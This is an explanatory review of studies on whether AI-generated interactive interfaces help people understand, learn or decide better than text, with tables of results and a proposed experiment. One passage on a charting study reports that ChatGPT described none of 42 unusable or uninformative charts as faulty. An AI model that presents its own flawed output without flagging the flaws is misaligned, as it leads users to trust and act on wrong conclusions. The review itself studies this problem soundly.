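People usually prefer generated interfaces to text, sometimes by a wide margin. It is less certain that these interfaces help them learn more or make better decisions. In one experiment, students caught more errors in maths solutions when they could step through the working. In another, pictures raised scores in a biology lesson. But two comparisons of interactive and static teaching found no clear difference. No published study appears to have tested Intelligent UI itself.

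The two largest studies of generated interfaces measured only what people preferred, not whether they understood more or made correct decisions, and these don't always go together. Someone may enjoy using a mortgage calculator without learning how interest works, or may understand the explanation and still choose the more expensive loan.

### Which answer do people prefer?

Leviathan and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and left out eight of them. They showed each pair of finished answers to two raters. The raters preferred Google's generated pages to formatted text 82.8% of the time and the text 13.9% of the time. Raters chose pages made by web developers hired for the study over the generated ones in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated ones in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest.

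The same raters preferred formatted text to plain text by 81.1% to 1.1%. Headings and bullet points were enough to produce that gap, so a large preference for generated pages could come mostly from their appearance.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared generated interfaces with text answers to 100 questions written by an AI model. Three of the study's 428 annotators judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred the interfaces to text from Claude 3.7 by 84% to 12%, and to text from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 69% to 30%. The comparison with Claude was somewhat unfair because the researchers removed artifacts from about a quarter of its ordinary replies, some of which may have lost their most useful part. Against GPT-4o, the interfaces won by 80% to 13% on looks, but by only 54% to 41% on how efficiently they helped with the task.

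The margin shrank again in a second study, in which 76 participants each supplied five questions they would normally ask a chatbot. They preferred the interface for 50.8% of the questions and text for 41.1%. Leaving out ties, that is about 193 wins to 156, which is barely enough to rule out chance even if each person's five answers are treated as independent. This study is probably the best available guide to ordinary ChatGPT use, and it suggests a much smaller advantage than the 84% figure does.

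People's preferences also differ widely, which an average doesn't show. About 30% of those participants chose the interface for at least four of their five questions, while 18% chose text that often. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of generated interfaces and often disagreed about which was better. A setting for fewer visuals is therefore useful even if most people never change it.

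People sometimes find text more useful than an interactive display. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), 12 of 20 people rated a chatbot as more useful than a dashboard, and only two rated the dashboard higher. A chatbot can give the answer directly, whereas people have to find it themselves on a dashboard.

### Do people understand or remember more?

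*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) randomly assigned 124 people to learn about meiosis, a type of cell division, with one of three tools: a chatbot that answered with text and textbook pictures, the same chatbot without the pictures, or a searchable textbook. Everyone then took a ten-question test.

| Tool | Average score out of 10 |
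|---|---|
| Chatbot with text and pictures | 7.24 |
| Chatbot with text only | 6.55 |
| Searchable textbook | 6.77 |

Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant. People learned less from the text-only version but rated the two about equally for ease of use, engagement and clarity, so a preference survey would not have shown the benefit of the pictures.

Seven of the ten test questions were about visual material, which favoured the version with pictures. The pictures were also static, so the result supports adding a good diagram to an answer but doesn't show that people benefit from being able to move its parts.

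The evidence on interactive features is mixed. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites earlier research in science and mathematics showing that students benefit more from working with a dynamic model than from looking at a static one. In *PatchLens* (2026), people who used an interactive guide to the inner workings of an AI model answered most conceptual questions more accurately than people who read a blog tutorial.

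*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations about AI with static material and found no statistically significant difference in learning. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), eight people studied mathematical proofs with both an interactive chatbot and an ordinary one. They clearly preferred the interactive one, but their quiz scores averaged 80.0% with it and 77.5% with the ordinary one, a gap too small to mean anything with eight people.

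One reason for the mixed results may be that people get no guidance on what to look for from a simulation alone. *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that students learn little from exploring without guidance. The system it describes, which uses Google's Gemini, therefore adds a series of goals, hints and worked solutions to each simulation. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a model of a pendulum may get only the sliders, without any of this help.

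Quality was a problem too. Only 3.5% of the system's simulations passed all of its automatic checks on the first attempt, compared with 69.3% after ten rounds of corrections. The checks were strict, and the simulations were more complicated than a typical ChatGPT tool. But ChatGPT streams its answers, so it can't correct a whole tool ten times before showing it. Teachers accepted 86% of the finished simulations they rated. Kovshov and colleagues haven't yet measured how much students learn from them.

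### Do people make fewer mistakes?

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that interactivity improves judgement. In the study, 125 university students checked ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The other groups got the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code, or a diagram, all with buttons for moving through it.

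| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results needs some caution because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who marked every one wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did, so an interface that merely made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. The second column is more convincing because a student had to locate the mistake. The differences in time weren't statistically significant when the researchers compared the formats in pairs.

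The interactive versions also had colour coding and a summary of the problem, which the text version lacked. Some of the improvement may have come from those features, which a well-formatted static answer could also provide.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tested whether generated forms help an AI system carry out requests such as changing a flight. It compared a system that used forms with a text-based one on 300 tasks, with three attempts at each. Averaged over nine models, the share of tasks completed at least once was 4.48 percentage points higher with the form-based system, though the two systems also differed in other ways. Another AI model played the customer. It could see the form's code and the correct final action, so it may have coped with confusing forms better than a person would.

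Faulty forms caused many of the failures. One form let the customer choose only one hotel when the task required two. Another fixed the cabin class as "Economy" when the customer wanted "Premium Economy". In a text chat, the customer could have typed the right answer.

Six human reviewers also tried 100 of the tasks. They needed an average of 1.2 exchanges with a form and 3.4 with text. But the researchers had chosen tasks for which the forms worked reliably, and each conversation continued until the system had done the right thing. The result shows that a working form reduces back-and-forth, but it doesn't show that forms prevent mistakes. It also doesn't measure time, because filling in six fields and pressing "Submit" counted as one exchange.

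### When do controls help?

Controls should help most when a person wants to change an assumption and see what happens, as with the savings calculator. The research on simulations in teaching supports this, though not consistently, and none of these studies tested everyday financial decisions.

The case for interactive answers is a little stronger when people are comparing options. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a critique of using chat for data analysis, argues that picking from a list takes less effort than remembering what to ask for. It cites a 2022 experiment in which people found chatbots more mentally demanding than menus for the same tasks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions. The chatbot's accuracy relative to the dashboard's fell by about 11 percentage points between the easiest and hardest tasks, which fits the idea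 that text is fine for looking up one fact but less suitable for weighing several.

Visual guidance can also help people use complicated software. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that changes a program's own interface to guide the user. People worked faster with the tool than with a chat assistant, and completed 100% of the tasks correctly, compared with 91.7% with the assistant. The gain in accuracy came mainly from one of the two programs tested.

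The argument for maps rests mostly on common sense. A paragraph can list four hotels and their distances from the station, but the reader has to work out which two are next to each other. Zhou and colleagues' diagram scored highest of the formats they tested, which hints that layout helps people see connections, but it didn't score significantly higher than the other interactive versions.

### Clutter, delays and screen readers

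An interface gives people more to look at, which can be a drawback when the question is simple. Chen and colleagues' annotators preferred interfaces for 80% of detailed questions and 73% of short ones. Some who chose text thought the interface made an easy question more complicated. In the meiosis study, seven people complained of being overloaded by the chatbot with pictures and five by the text-only one, a difference too small to show whether pictures make overload more likely.

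Slow answers could cancel out the benefit. Chen and colleagues' system sometimes took several minutes because it kept revising its work. The forms in *When Interfaces Speak* appeared live, and most reviewers found the wait acceptable for 85 of the 100 tasks. ChatGPT should be faster for simple tools, judging by the bill splitter that Pathak got in a couple of seconds.

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. It can read a paragraph without difficulty, but a slider needs a spoken label and keyboard control, and a chart needs a description. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (2026) reports that systems that generate interfaces still apply accessibility standards poorly, and that most can't check whether their results meet them. OpenAI's ready-made parts could avoid some of these problems, but only if the model labels them sensibly and puts them in a logical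 order.

Generated interfaces can also improve accessibility. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) draws on six studies of online marketplaces with blind, low-vision and older users. One of the resulting tools rewrites web pages to work better with screen readers. Ryskeldiev is arguing from his own research, so the paper shows what is possible more than what ChatGPT does today.

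Plain text isn't necessarily the best choice for screen-reader users either. *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026) compared a question-and-answer interface with a document-browsing one and found that the question-and-answer interface could be worse for open-ended exploration. Participants were also often poor at judging which interface had helped them learn. Asking blind users which format they like is necessary, but their answers won't fully show how well it works for them.

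### Do people trust a tidy chart too much?

In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), Lee, Ward and colleagues watched 20 people without training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars. The study predates Intelligent UI. Of the 178 charts, 22 were unusable and another 20 supported little or no useful interpretation. ChatGPT did not describe any of these 42 as faulty, though it suggested optional improvements to 30 of them.

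The participants were still fairly confident in the results, with an average rating of 3.73 out of 5. They tried to check the data or calculations only three times in 60 sessions. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked.

Checking would have been worthwhile. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but the trends went in opposite directions because one chart showed yearly averages and the other yearly totals. Participants also wrote down 11 false conclusions, 10 of them from charts with design or readability problems.

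The study had no text-only group, so it can't show whether people trust a chart more than a paragraph containing the same mistake. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that they might. Of the comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated interface, though many of the people who made them thought both answers were reasonable. Presentation seems to have made similar information look more authoritative.

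The students in Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, became better at finding errors. The interfaces they used showed every step of the reasoning, and the students knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. A finished chart usually shows only the result, and few people open ChatGPT to look for its mistakes. People's trust in an interactive answer is therefore more likely to be justified if the answer shows its formula and data.

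### How far do the results apply to ChatGPT?

The main studies differ from ordinary ChatGPT use in several ways.

| Study | What it measured | Model | Who chose the questions | Did waiting count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues | Preference | Gemini 3 | LMArena users and the researchers | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Preference | Claude 3.7 for the interfaces | An AI model, then participants | Apparently not |
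| Taneja and colleagues | Understanding and ratings | GPT-4.1 | Participants, on a set topic | Yes, as part of the lesson |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct judgements and time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Researchers, from a maths test | No; pages made in advance |
| *When Interfaces Speak*, human reviewers | Number of exchanges | Four models, including GPT-5.4 | Researchers | Rated separately |
| Lee and colleagues | Chart quality, conclusions and trust | ChatGPT before GPT-6 | Researchers | No time limit |

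Newer models probably make fewer broken tools. When Leviathan and colleagues ran their system on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% of its outputs had errors, compared with none for Gemini 3. The 2025 results may understate what a current model can do. But written answers have improved as well, so the gap could have widened or narrowed.

The largest difference is that ChatGPT can choose between text and an interface. Chen and colleagues' system built an interface for every question, including those that didn't need one, so their study couldn't measure how well a model chooses. GPT-6 could do better than either format alone if it used text for the roughly four in ten questions where people preferred it and an interface for most of the others, but bad choices could make its answers worse than plain text.

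### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would give people the same questions with visuals on and off, then compare the quality of their decisions and the time they took. It should include a third version with static charts and tables but no controls. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether people benefited from the interactivity or just from a clearer layout.

For example, one fridge costs €500 and uses €60 of electricity a year, and another costs €620 and uses €35. Participants would ask ChatGPT which is cheaper over ten years. The second is cheaper, at €970 against €1,100. The researchers would then ask them to imagine moving in four years and leaving the fridge behind, which makes the first cheaper, at €740 against €760. Someone with a slider can change the number of years, while someone with text has to do the sum or ask again. The study should also include questions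 that need no interface, to test whether unnecessary visuals slow people down.

Each participant could answer 12 questions, four in each format, with the formats rotated so that every question appears equally often in all three. If people made the right decision 70% of the time with text and 75% with interactive answers, researchers would need about 1,250 answers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. 320 participants would provide 1,280. Researchers should repeat the test for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol, and recruit a separate group of screen-reader users.

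Researchers should time each participant from sending the question to submitting a decision, so that the total includes waiting, follow-up questions and attempts to repair a broken tool. They should keep the results from broken tools, because real users have to deal with them too. Participants should also say how confident they are before they learn the right answer. If interactive answers raised confidence more on wrong decisions than on right ones, that would be direct evidence of unearned trust. A short test a week later, without ChatGPT, would show what people remembered.

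OpenAI could run this experiment most cleanly, because it can switch the visuals off without changing anything else. Outside researchers would have to ask for plain text in the prompt, since the "Simple" setting still shows some visuals. That request might also change what the model writes, so they would need to check that the text and visual answers contained the same facts.
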